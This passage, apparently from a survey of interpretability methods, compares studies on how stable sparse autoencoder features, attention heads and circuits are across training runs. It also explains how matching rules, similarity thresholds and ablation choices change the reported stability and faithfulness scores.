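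Firing frequency is less consistently related to whether a feature reappears than in Song and colleagues' table. The features that fired most often in Paulo and Belrose's base SAE reappeared in all eight others, and those that fired least often reappeared in none. Between these extremes, though, many orphans fired more often than features that all nine SAEs shared. Standardising by frequency would therefore remove only part of the difference between two sets of features.

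Earlier studies reported that more than 90% of SAE features in GPT-2 were shared across seeds. The SAEs in those studies had fewer features than Paulo and Belrose's and used an L1 penalty instead of TopK. Paulo and Belrose found that both choices increase overlap, so the earlier reports don't contradict their results. Differences in what the seeds controlled can't explain the high figure, because the seeds in one of the earlier studies, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, also changed the data, which should lower overlap.

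### The disagreement over TopK and L1

Song and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about architecture. In their experiments, TopK SAEs were the most consistent of seven types, and the Standard SAE, which uses an L1 penalty on its activations, was the least. They scored each pair of SAEs with the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC):

PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/n) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)|, summed over all n matched pairs

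Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the decoder directions of the i-th pair that the Hungarian algorithm matched. The absolute value means that two directions pointing exactly opposite ways count as identical. The average covers the whole dictionary, including dead features. The main results were:

| SAE type | How it limits active features | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | keeps the k largest for each input | 0.818 | 0.790 |
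| BatchTopK | keeps k per input on average | 0.766 | 0.740 |
| Gated | L1 penalty on a separate on/off gate | 0.737 | 0.703 |
| JumpReLU | learned threshold for each feature | 0.495 | 0.741 |
| Standard | L1 penalty on activations | 0.474 | 0.572 |

Brzozowski and Chung point out that both teams changed the initial weights and kept the data order fixed, so the disagreement doesn't come from what they varied. The difference in formula doesn't fully explain it either. Paulo and Belrose's 42% is a share and Song and colleagues' 0.818 is a mean, but Paulo and Belrose also report mean similarities for their TopK pair of 0.72 for features whose encoder and decoder matchings agreed and 0.33 for the rest, so their overall mean must be below 0.72. Longer training can't explain the gap, because Paulo and Belrose trained on 16 times as many tokens as Song and colleagues and found that more training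 increases overlap, which would have made their result higher, not lower.

Brzozowski and Chung report that Paulo and Belrose, in a public discussion of their paper, suggested that different numbers of dead features might explain part of the conflict. Song and colleagues' results offer some support. On Pythia-160M, the two SAE types with low scores were Standard and JumpReLU, which they describe as having more dead features than TopK and Gated. The scores follow the L1 penalty less closely, since JumpReLU scored low without the penalty and Gated scored higher with it.

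The features in the frequency table above, which all fire at least occasionally, have a mean similarity of 0.83. If the Standard SAE's live features were equally stable and its dead features added nothing, a score of 0.474 would require about 57% of its features to be alive (0.57 × 0.83 ≈ 0.47) and 43% to be dead. The dead share would have to be somewhat higher in practice, because the matching finds some similarity even between random directions, so dead features add a little to the score. A different mix of frequent and rare features could not produce such a low score by itself, because even the rarest group in the TopK SAE averaged 0.514. The Standard SAE must therefore have either many dead features or less stable live ones.

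The conflicting results for Gated SAEs are harder to explain this way. Paulo and Belrose found that Gated SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs in GPT-2, while Song and colleagues scored them lower, at 0.737 against 0.818. By the same calculation, about 11% of the Gated SAE's features would have to be dead for its live features even to match TopK's, but Song and colleagues found few dead features in Gated SAEs.

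The two teams also chose their settings differently. Song and colleagues tried several sparsity settings for each SAE type and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, while Paulo and Belrose report that TopK SAEs depended more on the seed even at equal sparsity. For TopK on Pythia-160M, the best setting was k = 20, the smallest that Song and colleagues tried, which fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that overlap falls as k rises. For the Standard SAE, the best setting was the strongest penalty Song and colleagues tried, so an even stronger one might have scored higher. The models also differed, which can change scores considerably. JumpReLU scored 0.495 on Pythia and 0.741 on Gemma.

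Dead features probably account for part of the Standard SAE's low score, but they don't explain the whole disagreement. A proper test would take SAEs of both types from both studies, drop the dead features, and compare the live ones within the same frequency groups, using the same mix of groups for both types. If L1 SAEs still scored higher in one study and TopK SAEs in the other, the cause would have to be the models or the training settings.

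Song and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect TopK SAEs to be stable. If an SAE reconstructs its data perfectly with exactly k active features, and the data contain enough different combinations of features, then only one dictionary fits, apart from the order and scaling of its features. Real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly, and nobody knows the right k for a language model, so the theorem doesn't establish which type is more stable in practice.

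### Attention heads and the choice of layers

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, studied a larger source of variation in attention heads by retraining the language models themselves from new random weights. They tested 26 configurations with 2 to 12 layers and trained 50 copies of each, except for the two versions of GPT-2 small, for which they trained 5 copies each.

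Their method avoids the problem that separately trained models have no shared coordinates. When a model reads a prompt, each head produces a table of attention scores, which record how much weight each token gives to every earlier one. The rows and columns are tokens, so they mean the same thing in every copy. Bali and colleagues took the cosine similarity between two heads' tables and averaged it over 100 prompts. The stability of a head h is then

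S(h) = average over the other copies of [max over heads j in the same layer of similarity(h, j)]

In a model with 8 layers and 8 heads per layer, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the last layer. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. It was widest in the 8- and 12-layer models, where the least stable layer was usually near the middle.

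A paper that examined only layer 1 of this model would conclude that retraining reproduces attention heads almost perfectly, while one that examined only layer 5 would conclude that it changes them considerably. Averages also depend on which layers are included. Suppose, keeping the values for those two layers, that the eight layers scored 1.00, 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.70, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.90. The mean over all layers is 0.84, but a paper that sampled layers 1, 2 and 8 would report 0.95, and one that sampled layers 4, 5 and 6 would report 0.73. The second paper might well attribute the difference to its model or method rather than to its choice of layers.

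Paulo and Belrose found the lowest overlap in SAE features in the early and last layers, where Bali and colleagues found the most stable attention heads. A study of only the first and last layers would therefore make heads look more stable than they are and SAE features look less stable.

Layers can be standardised like frequency groups, by giving each layer the same weight in both studies. If the models have different depths, matching layers by relative depth makes more sense than matching them by number. Layer 5 is 63% of the way through an 8-layer model but 42% of the way through a 12-layer one.

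Some of the pattern may come from the measure. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in early and late layers resemble their neighbours in the same layer, while heads in the middle are more distinctive. The formula takes the best match and lets several heads share it, so a head in a layer of near-copies has many possible good matches. Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, plausibly because heads have fewer ways to differ on a short prompt. The first token, for example, can attend only to itself.

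Training choices changed the stability scores without changing how well the models predicted text. Bali and colleagues trained matching sets of models with Adam, a standard method for updating weights, and AdamW, a version that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step (weight decay). AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without MLPs, and it narrowed the gap in stability between layers. The gains were small in 2- and 4-layer models with MLPs. Two studies of the same architecture could therefore disagree about how stable its heads are because only one used weight decay.

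Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads that write to it. This is plausible, since different sets of heads can add up to similar totals, but the comparison uses two scales. They measured the residual stream with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether two models represent the same pairs of prompts as similar and ignores any rotation of the activations. A CKA of 0.9 for the residual stream and an attention similarity of 0.7 for the heads would not show which changed more. AdamW's effect is easier to interpret because they used the same measure for both sets of heads.

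A plain average over heads also treats them as equally important. When Bali and colleagues switched off heads one at a time, the unstable heads in later layers tended to matter more to the model's predictions, although the correlations were small and noisy. Suppose a late layer has two heads with stabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and removing the second does three times as much damage as removing the first. Their plain average is 0.70, but their average weighted by importance is (1 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.60.

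## Matching rules and similarity thresholds

Two studies can vary the same thing between runs and count the same features, yet disagree about how many reappear, because they may use different criteria for what counts as the same feature. Each study needs a matching rule, which pairs features from one SAE with features from another, and a threshold for how similar a pair must be. A study with more than two SAEs also needs a criterion for how many of the other SAEs must contain a match.

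### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one pairs

The simplest rule matches each feature in SAE A to its nearest neighbour in SAE B, the feature with the highest cosine similarity. This is many-to-one matching, because several features in A can have the same nearest neighbour. The Hungarian algorithm instead matches features one to one in the way that maximises total similarity.

Either rule can use decoder directions, which determine what a feature adds to the reconstruction, or encoder directions, which determine when it fires. Suppose two SAEs have three features each, with these similarities (decoder / encoder):

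| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.60 / 0.50 | 0.20 / 0.10 |
| a₂ | 0.90 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.80 | 0.30 / 0.20 |
| a₃ | 0.10 / 0.20 | 0.25 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.75 |

With decoder similarity alone and a cut-off of 0.7, nearest-neighbour matching finds a match for all three features, pairing both a₁ and a₂ with b₁, and a₃ with b₃. The Hungarian algorithm can use b₁ only once, and it maximises total similarity rather than the number of pairs above the cut-off. Pairing a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂ gives 0.95 + 0.50 = 1.45, while pairing a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁ gives 0.60 + 0.90 = 1.50, so the algorithm returns the second pairing. This leaves a₁ below the cut-off at 0.60, even though a₁ and b₁ are the closest pair in the table.

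Matching by encoder similarity gives a different pairing, a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂. Paulo and Belrose's rule requires the encoder and decoder pairings to agree, so only a₃ counts as shared. A looser rule pairs each feature with its nearest neighbour by decoder similarity and requires the pair's encoder similarity to reach 0.7 too. This rule accepts a₁ and a₃ but rejects a₂, which has almost the same decoder direction as b₁ but responds to different inputs.

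| Rule | Features with a match | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, decoder only | a₁, a₂, a₃ | 100% |
| Hungarian, decoder only | a₂, a₃ | 67% |
| Nearest neighbour, decoder and encoder | a₁, a₃ | 67% |
| Hungarian, decoder and encoder pairings agree | a₃ | 33% |

Two of the rules give 67% but accept different features. Nearest-neighbour scores also depend on which SAE the comparison starts from. When features are matched by decoder, all of A's features have a match in B, but only two of B's features have a match in A, because b₂'s nearest neighbour is a₁, with a similarity of 0.60.

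In large dictionaries, the choice between nearest neighbours and the Hungarian algorithm seems to matter little. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched from one to the other, the two sets of matched features had a Jaccard index of 0.978. They prefer nearest neighbours, which take much less computation.

Requiring the encoder to agree can matter far more. Jedryszek and Crook report three measures side by side: the mean similarity of each feature's nearest neighbour by decoder, the share of features for which that similarity exceeds 0.7, and the share that pass a strict test like Paulo and Belrose's. These are their results for SAEs trained on handwritten digits, as shares of all features:

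| Weight penalty | Mean nearest similarity | Nearest above 0.7 | Strictly shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.478 | 48.3% | 1.7% |
| L1 | 0.549 | 51.6% | 14.1% |
| L2 | 0.386 | 42.9% | 12.5% |

Without a penalty, almost half the features have a close decoder match, but fewer than 2% pass the strict test. The L2 penalty lowers both decoder measures but raises the share that pass the strict test about sevenfold. Dead features probably explain the lower decoder scores. About 56% of features were alive with the L2 penalty, and if none of the dead ones had a match, about 77% of the live ones did (42.9 / 55.7). On Pythia-70M, all three measures improved with the penalty. Mean similarity among live features rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7, and the share above 0.7 rose from under 10% to about 50%.

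### The share above a cut-off

If mᵢ is the similarity between feature i and its match, the share of n features that pass a cut-off t is

S(t) = (1/n) × Σ 1[mᵢ ≥ t], summed over all features i

where 1[mᵢ ≥ t] is 1 if the feature passes and 0 if it doesn't. Raising the cut-off can only lower S. The drop is the share of features with similarities between the old cut-off and the new one, so a score is sensitive to the cut-off only if many features lie close to it.

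Suppose half of one SAE's features have similarities close to 0.92 and the other half close to 0.25. In another SAE, the similarities are normally distributed with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.15.

| Cut-off | Two separate peaks | One broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 25% |

Raising the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.8 leaves the score at 50% for the SAE with two peaks, because almost no features lie between those values. The same change reduces the score from 75% to 25% for the SAE with one broad peak. The SAE with the broad peak therefore appears more stable than the other at 0.6 but less stable at 0.8.

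The mean similarity needs no cut-off, but it doesn't show how many features match closely. For similarities between 0 and 1, the mean equals the area under the curve S(t), and curves of very different shapes can have the same area. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) trained SAEs on small networks that solve equations from physics. After one-to-one matching, the mean similarity between seeds was between 0.33 and 0.37, depending on the equation, but only 1–2% of features exceeded 0.7. Part of that mean is expected by chance. Each SAE has 512 features in 128 dimensions, and the nearest of that many random directions has an average similarity of about 0.27 to a given direction.

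Many SAE studies use a similarity threshold of 0.7 because earlier ones did. Gerasimov and colleagues took it from a previous paper, and Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, took it from them. The threshold is high enough to exclude chance matches. Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one SAE's directions, which keeps the angles between its own features but destroys any correspondence with the other SAE. After the rotation, no pair reached 0.7.

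Gerasimov and colleagues also tested how much the cut-off matters. They trained several types of SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2 and called a feature stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs of its type, and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. With a cut-off of 0.7 and similar numbers of active features, the results were:

| SAE type | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
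| L1 penalty on activations | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| JumpReLU | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| BatchTopK | 52.3% | 9.7% | 89.2% |
| TopK | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

As the cut-off rose, the stable share fell and the unstable share rose for every type, so a figure such as 52% means little without its cut-off. But the ranking within this experiment did not change, with L1 at the top, JumpReLU in the middle, and the two TopK variants almost identical.

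The ranking also agrees with Paulo and Belrose, and contradicts Song and colleagues, on whether TopK or L1 SAEs are more stable. Dead features would normally count as unstable, and only 0.3% of the L1 SAE's features were unstable, so very few can have been dead. This fits the suggestion that dead features lowered the score of Song and colleagues' Standard SAE. But the L1 SAE, though more stable, explained less of the variance than the TopK SAE.

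As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Over a wide range of cut-offs, few of these SAEs' features were stable, while the SAEs on the trained model kept a large group of stable features. Automated descriptions of features could still score highly on the random model, so a plausible description cannot replace a stability test.

### Do matched features have the same effect?

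A similarity of 0.7 rules out chance, but it doesn't establish that two features do the same thing. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this directly in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two image models. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, sampled 128 features from each SAE and used the Hungarian algorithm on decoder directions to find each feature's match in the other four. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting. For each pair, Li subtracted one feature's contribution from a layer, ran the rest of the model and recorded the change in the output, then did the same with the matched feature. The error is

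E = Σ|δ′ − δ|² / Σ|δ|²

where δ is the change from ablating the original feature, δ′ is the change from ablating its match, and the sums cover a set of images. A pair passes if E is at most 0.25.

| Setting | Pairs that pass | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Of these, pairs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 208 (41%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 281 (21%) |
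| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 226 (11%) |

Every pair that passed the ablation test had encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7, so a cut-off of 0.7 missed no functional matches in these settings. But many pairs with different effects were also above the cut-off. The cut-off and the ablation test gave different results for 8% to 11% of pairs.

A similarity threshold of 0.7 is too lenient for this purpose. Suppose two features fire on the same inputs and their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of c. However strongly the matched feature fires, it can't reproduce the part of the original that is perpendicular to its own direction, so the error at the ablated layer is at least 1 − c². At c = 0.7 that is 0.51, about twice Li's limit of 0.25. Meeting that limit requires a similarity of at least 0.87. Later layers can shrink or enlarge the difference,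 so this is only a guide to the error in the output.

Li used a separate setting to fit a stricter rule, requiring a decoder similarity of at least 0.96 and an encoder similarity of at least 0.71. The rule was wrong on 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs, or 2.2% to 3.4%. The low error rate is less informative for layer 6 of DINOv2, because most pairs there fail. In that layer, the rule missed 53 of the 304 pairs that passed, or 17%.

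Decoder similarity alone can fail completely. Li made copies of the SAEs in which every feature kept its decoder direction but received another feature's encoder. Each feature and its copy had a decoder similarity of 1, yet none of the 640 pairs passed. Li got more accurate predictions by comparing what two features add to the layer, which depends on when and how strongly they fire as well as on their directions. These predictions were wrong on only 23 to 34 pairs. Li added this comparison after scoring the planned ones, but it also outperformed the cosine rule on new images and on a second sample of features.

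The limit of 0.25 is itself a threshold, and the pass rates depend on it. For layer 6 of DINOv2, the pass rate is 7.5% with a limit of 0.1 and 16.3% with a limit of 0.5. For the smaller SAEs on layer 11, the corresponding rates are 61.1% and 74.9%. The order of the three settings by pass rate stays the same.

Li's results don't show how often a cut-off of 0.7 accepts features with different effects in language models. Lim and colleagues' results from Pythia-70M are somewhat reassuring. They correlated the activations of stable features with those of their matches, and the median correlation was 0.90 for SAEs with 64 or 128 active features, and at most 0.03 for the second-best match. The matched features therefore mostly fire on the same tokens, but Lim and colleagues did not ablate them to compare their effects.

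### Matches in every other run

"Stable" often means that a feature has a match in every other run, which becomes harder to satisfy as a study adds runs. If feature i has probability pᵢ of a match in any one other run, and matches in different runs are independent, the expected share of features with a match in all K other runs is

(1/n) × Σ pᵢᴷ, summed over all features i

Suppose each feature has an independent 60% chance of a match in any other run. With two other runs, 0.6² = 36% of features match in both. With four, only 0.6⁴ = 13% match in all of them. A team that trains five SAEs will therefore report about a third as much stability as a team that trains three, even if the SAEs are equally good.

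The number of other runs has little effect on the share of features that match in all of them if features differ enough in how often they match. If half the features always match and the other half match 20% of the time, the average match rate is 60%. The share with a match in all the other runs is 52% with two other runs and 50% with four, because adding runs doesn't affect the half that always match.

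Li's data resemble the mixed case. The table shows how many of the 640 features in each setting passed the ablation test in all four other SAEs. The last column shows how many would have passed in all four if every feature had the same pass rate and the results were independent.

| Setting | Pass rate per pair | Passed in all four | Expected with equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 50 | 0.1 |
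| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 211 | 19 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 70% | 368 | 153 |

Some features pass in almost every comparison and others in almost none, so the pass rate per pair does not reliably predict how many features pass in every run.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often features reappeared across 96 SAEs by checking each feature against the other 95. The average match rate was about 75%. Match rates had two peaks, a larger one for features that reappeared in nearly every SAE and a smaller one for features that reappeared in almost none. This doesn't imply that the cosine similarities also have two peaks.

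The 95% requirement allows four misses in 95 comparisons, but it would allow none in a study with fewer than 20 other SAEs. Among features with reliable automated descriptions, 6,547 reappeared at least 95% of the time and another 1,053 reappeared between 90% and 95% of the time, so lowering the requirement to 90% would have increased the stable group by 16%.

Lim and colleagues trained only three SAEs per condition and handled partial matches differently. They labelled a feature stable if it had a match in both other SAEs and unstable if it had a match in neither, and excluded features with a match in just one. After a billion tokens of training with 64 active features, this exclusion raised the share of stable features from 64% to 76%.

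Leaving out partial matches can reverse the effect of adding runs on the stable share. If every feature has a 60% chance of a match in each other run, then with two other runs 36% of features are stable (matched in both) and 16% are unstable (matched in neither), so 69% of the labelled features are stable. With four other runs, 13% are stable and 2.6% are unstable, so the stable share of labelled features rises to 84% even though the stable share of all features falls by nearly two thirds.

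The labels also affect how predictable stability appears to be. Lim and colleagues wanted to identify stable features from a single SAE, without training others. They combined six statistics, including firing frequency and crowding, defined as a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest features in the same SAE. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature ranks above a randomly chosen unstable one, so 0.5 is chance. All six statistics together scored 0.869, crowding alone 0.816 and firing frequency alone 0.610.

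Lim and colleagues expected isolated features to be more stable, but found that crowded features were. Activation correlations were highest for the most crowded features, which is evidence against the possibility that a crowded feature passes the cut-off by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart. The combined score barely changed when Lim and colleagues also required a match's activations to correlate at 0.5 or more.

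These scores apply only to features at the two extremes, which are easier to tell apart than features across the full range. When Lim and colleagues trained five SAEs instead of three, the score for crowding rose from 0.812 to 0.857. They take this to mean that their result doesn't depend on having three seeds. The stricter labels may also have raised the score, because "all four" and "none of four" separate features more cleanly than "both" and "neither".

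### Unmatched features in shared subspaces

Two SAEs can describe the same part of activation space even when none of their features match. Suppose one SAE has the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest cosine similarity between a feature in one SAE and a feature in the other is 2/3. No feature therefore has a match at a cut-off of 0.7, though every feature would have one at 0.65.

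Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features are like this. They took the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features and measured how much of another SAE's unstable features lay within them:

captured share = |PX|² / |X|²

X contains the second SAE's unstable features, P projects them onto the space from the first SAE, and |·|² is the sum of the squared entries. The first SAE's space captured these features almost as well as a space of the same size from the second SAE.

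Some overlap is unavoidable because the unstable features occupy a large space. Their effective dimension was 59% to 65% of the model's 768 dimensions, against about 80% for stable features. A random space covering 59% of the dimensions would capture about 59% of a typical vector. Gerasimov and colleagues provide better evidence with a classifier they trained to recognise unstable features by their directions. It worked almost as well on another SAE as on the one it had learned from, which means that unstable features occupy similar regions in both.

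Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a shared subspace could cause instability by generating data from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 directions outside the plane almost perfectly with every seed, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The experiment shows that this mechanism can produce unstable features, though they acknowledge that it may not explain all unstable features in real models.

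Features can share a subspace without being interchangeable. If an unmatched feature's role were divided among several features in another SAE, a combination of those features should reproduce its effect. Li tested this by fitting a weighted sum of all the features in the other SAE to each original feature's contribution. In each setting, at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 pairs without high encoder and decoder similarities passed the ablation test. This result is compatible with that of Gerasimov and colleagues because they compared only directions, while Li's combinations also had to be active on the right parts of each image. The two studies also used different kinds of models.

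Unstable features seem to matter less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable features and sets of unstable ones four times as large, to compensate for how rarely unstable features fire. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions.

### Edges that recur across circuits

Comparing circuits from the same model doesn't require a matching rule, but the circuits depend on the threshold for keeping edges. Agreement between two circuits can also differ from agreement across many.

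In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits that recognise particular classes of image, such as zebras, in vision transformers. They went through the edges one at a time and removed those that had little effect on the model's score for the class. Circuits for the same class from different samples of images had Jaccard indices of 0.6 to 0.8. If two circuits are the same size, each then contains 75% to 89% of the other's edges.

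Two sets of circuits can have the same pairwise Jaccard index but differ in how many edges appear in every circuit. That number depends on each edge's inclusion frequency, the share of circuits that contain it. Suppose a researcher finds ten circuits of about 100 edges each. If 75 edges appear in all ten and the other 25 are different each time, any two circuits have a Jaccard index of 0.6. The index is also about 0.6 if each of 133 candidate edges has an independent 75% chance of appearing in any given circuit, but then only about 7 edges appear in all ten. Żukowska and colleagues report a shared core with additional edges that vary, which is closer to the first case.

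They attribute the variation to redundancy, meaning that the model has several partly overlapping ways to recognise a class. Sampling noise could also cause it, because an edge whose importance is close to the removal threshold may be kept with one sample of images and removed with another. They used 128 images per circuit. Repeating the search with larger samples could help distinguish the two explanations, because noise near the threshold should shrink as the sample grows, while variation from redundancy could persist.

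The threshold also differs between classes, because Żukowska and colleagues set it separately for each one to keep more than 80% of the model's performance. In OpenCLIP, one of their two models, the circuits for two breeds of corgi overlapped much more with each other than with the circuit for a fish, the tench. The two corgi circuits used the same threshold, while the tench's was about twice as high. Similar animals may well share more of the model's edges, but comparing the circuits at one common threshold would show how much of the difference in overlap comes from the threshold.

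## How ablation and averaging choices change a circuit's faithfulness score

Two teams can give the same circuit different faithfulness scores because there are many ways to disable the rest of the model and to average the results. Miller and colleagues were the first to compare these choices broadly. They kept the components of three published circuits fixed and changed only how they measured faithfulness. Later researchers have mostly treated the paper as a warning and repeated their main experiments with a second kind of ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, repeats its zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation. Others have studied single choices in more detail, sometimes with opposite results.

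### Six choices in an ablation test

Miller and colleagues describe a test by six choices:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads and MLPs, single neurons or SAE features
- whether to ablate nodes (whole components), edges, or paths (chains of edges)
- what to put in place of the original activation, which can be zero, random noise, a mean, or the activation from another prompt (resampling)
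- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to start from a clean prompt and destroy information, or from a corrupted prompt and restore it
- whether to change the circuit or its complement, which is everything outside the circuit

They classified seven earlier studies this way: Vig et al. on gender bias, Meng et al. on factual recall, Wang et al. on IOI, Conmy et al. on automated circuit discovery, Heimersheim and Janiak on Python docstrings, Hanna et al. on Greater-Than, and Nanda et al. on the sports that famous athletes play.

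| Study | Parts | Ablated unit | New value | Positions | Direction | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig | heads, neurons | node | resampled, clean | all | restore | circuit |
| Meng | layers | node | resampled, clean | specified | restore | circuit |
| Wang | heads | node | mean | specified | destroy | complement |
| Conmy | heads, MLPs | edge | resampled, corrupted | all | destroy | complement |
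| Heimersheim | heads | node | resampled, clean | all | restore | circuit |
| Hanna | heads, MLPs | path | resampled, corrupted | all | destroy | complement |
| Nanda | heads, MLPs | path | resampled, corrupted | specified | destroy | complement |

No two rows of the table are the same, and some entries are uncertain. An appendix to the same paper describes the docstring test as ablating the complement, and Miller and colleagues write in a post about the paper that the sports study used mean ablation.

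How small a circuit looks depends on how the model is divided into parts. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, divided a model with the same architecture into about 46,000 MLP units and attention channels, and found that eight were typically enough to produce a given prediction. Oskin zeroed the other components only at the position where the model makes the prediction, so the eight were enough at that position, given the model's normal processing of the earlier words in the prompt.

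Mean and resample ablation keep whatever part of a node's output is the same across the reference prompts, while zero ablation removes it. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes a toy model in which node A solves the task alone and two other nodes always output +1 and −1, which cancel. A circuit that includes A and the +1 node but omits the −1 node fails under zero ablation because its output is off by 1. The same circuit scores perfectly under mean or resample ablation because the omitted node still outputs −1.

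Mean ablation and resampling can also give different results with the same reference prompts. Suppose a component outputs −2 on half of the prompts and +2 on the other half, and a later component leaves positive inputs unchanged but turns negative ones into 0. With mean ablation, the later component receives 0 and outputs 0. With resampling, it receives −2 or +2, so it outputs 0 or 2, for an average of 1.

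The last two choices in the list combine into four tests, which ask different things of a circuit:

| Prompt | Change | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ablate the circuit | The model fails |
| Clean | Ablate the complement | The model still succeeds |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | The model succeeds again |
| Corrupted | Restore the complement | The model still fails |

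Ablating everything outside the circuit and restoring the circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run both test whether the circuit is sufficient, but restoring is more lenient because components outside the circuit can also transmit the clean information. Replacing every edge outside the circuit with its corrupted value blocks those routes.

Ablating the circuit tests whether the model needs it, and redundancy can make the result differ from the sufficiency result. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that normally copy the correct name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The heads that one method selected preserved much of the model's accuracy when everything else was set to zero, but removing them did far less damage than removing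 the heads in the paper's main circuit. The paper suggests that redundancy or the removal of interfering heads can produce a high score under zero ablation.

### Variations on the 87% score

Wang and colleagues got their 87% faithfulness score by mean-ablating the heads outside the circuit and averaging the logit differences over all prompts before dividing. They treated each pair of a head and a token position as a node, so a head in the circuit stayed active only at the positions listed for it in the circuit.

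Miller and colleagues changed these details and recorded which way the score moved:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Higher, to about 150% |
| Resample instead of using a mean | Lower |
| Ablate at all positions instead of the specified ones | Lower |
| Use more prompts to compute the mean | Higher |
| Average the ratios instead of dividing the averages | Higher |

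Resampling had a statistically significant effect with node ablation but not with edge ablation. Prompts that name the subject first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John...") scored higher than prompts that name the indirect object first.

A faithful circuit should match the model, so a score of 150% is worse than 87%. Wang and colleagues define faithfulness as the gap between the circuit's average logit difference and the model's, and in their test this gap was 0.46. At 150% it would be about 1.8. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but ablated nodes, which left in place many connections between the circuit's heads that were not part of the circuit. The circuit's own edges produce a larger logit difference than the full model, so the remaining connections must reduce the difference on balance.

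Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that the stricter edge test can also lower a score. They used a copying task in which a model sees, for example, A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. They searched for circuits in five Pythia models under five conditions (four bands of word frequency and a mixture of them), then scored the core of edges that appeared in the circuits for all five. The stricter test kept only those edges, while the looser one kept every outgoing edge of any component with at least one edge in the core, which resembles node ablation. Accuracy was higher under the looser test by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest, where it rose from about 0.12 to about 0.97.

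The core is incomplete by design, so these gaps are larger than they would be for a full circuit. In the largest model, the full circuits already had an accuracy of 0.88 with only their own edges, so a looser test could add at most 0.12. The effect runs in the opposite direction from IOI because the extra edges help with copying here but reduce the logit difference in IOI.

Respecting token positions doesn't have a consistent effect on the score either. It gave a higher score than ignoring them for IOI, but a much lower one for the docstring circuit, which comes from a small attention-only model that completes the documentation of a Python function. Heimersheim and Janiak reported that this circuit gave the right word on 58% of prompts, against 56% for the full model, but their test ignored the positions they had specified for its edges. When Miller and colleagues took those positions into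 account, accuracy dropped sharply, which suggests that important computation also happens at positions the circuit leaves out. Because the direction of these effects varies, no fixed correction can convert a score from one kind of test to another.

Miller and colleagues found that the IOI score rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean, and that a very small number reproduced the original 87%. They write in their paper that the original used about seven prompts per template, and in their post that about four reproduce the figure. They suspect an oversight in the code. The public IOI code divides the requested number of prompts among the 15 templates, so a request for 100 would leave about seven for each.

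They suggest that a mean over a few prompts still contains traces of particular names and pushes the model towards particular wrong answers, while a mean over many prompts only removes information. This would also explain why resampling scores lower, since a resampled activation is a mean over a single prompt.

### Dividing the averages or averaging the ratios

Suppose a test has three prompts, with these logit differences:

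| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Circuit / full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |

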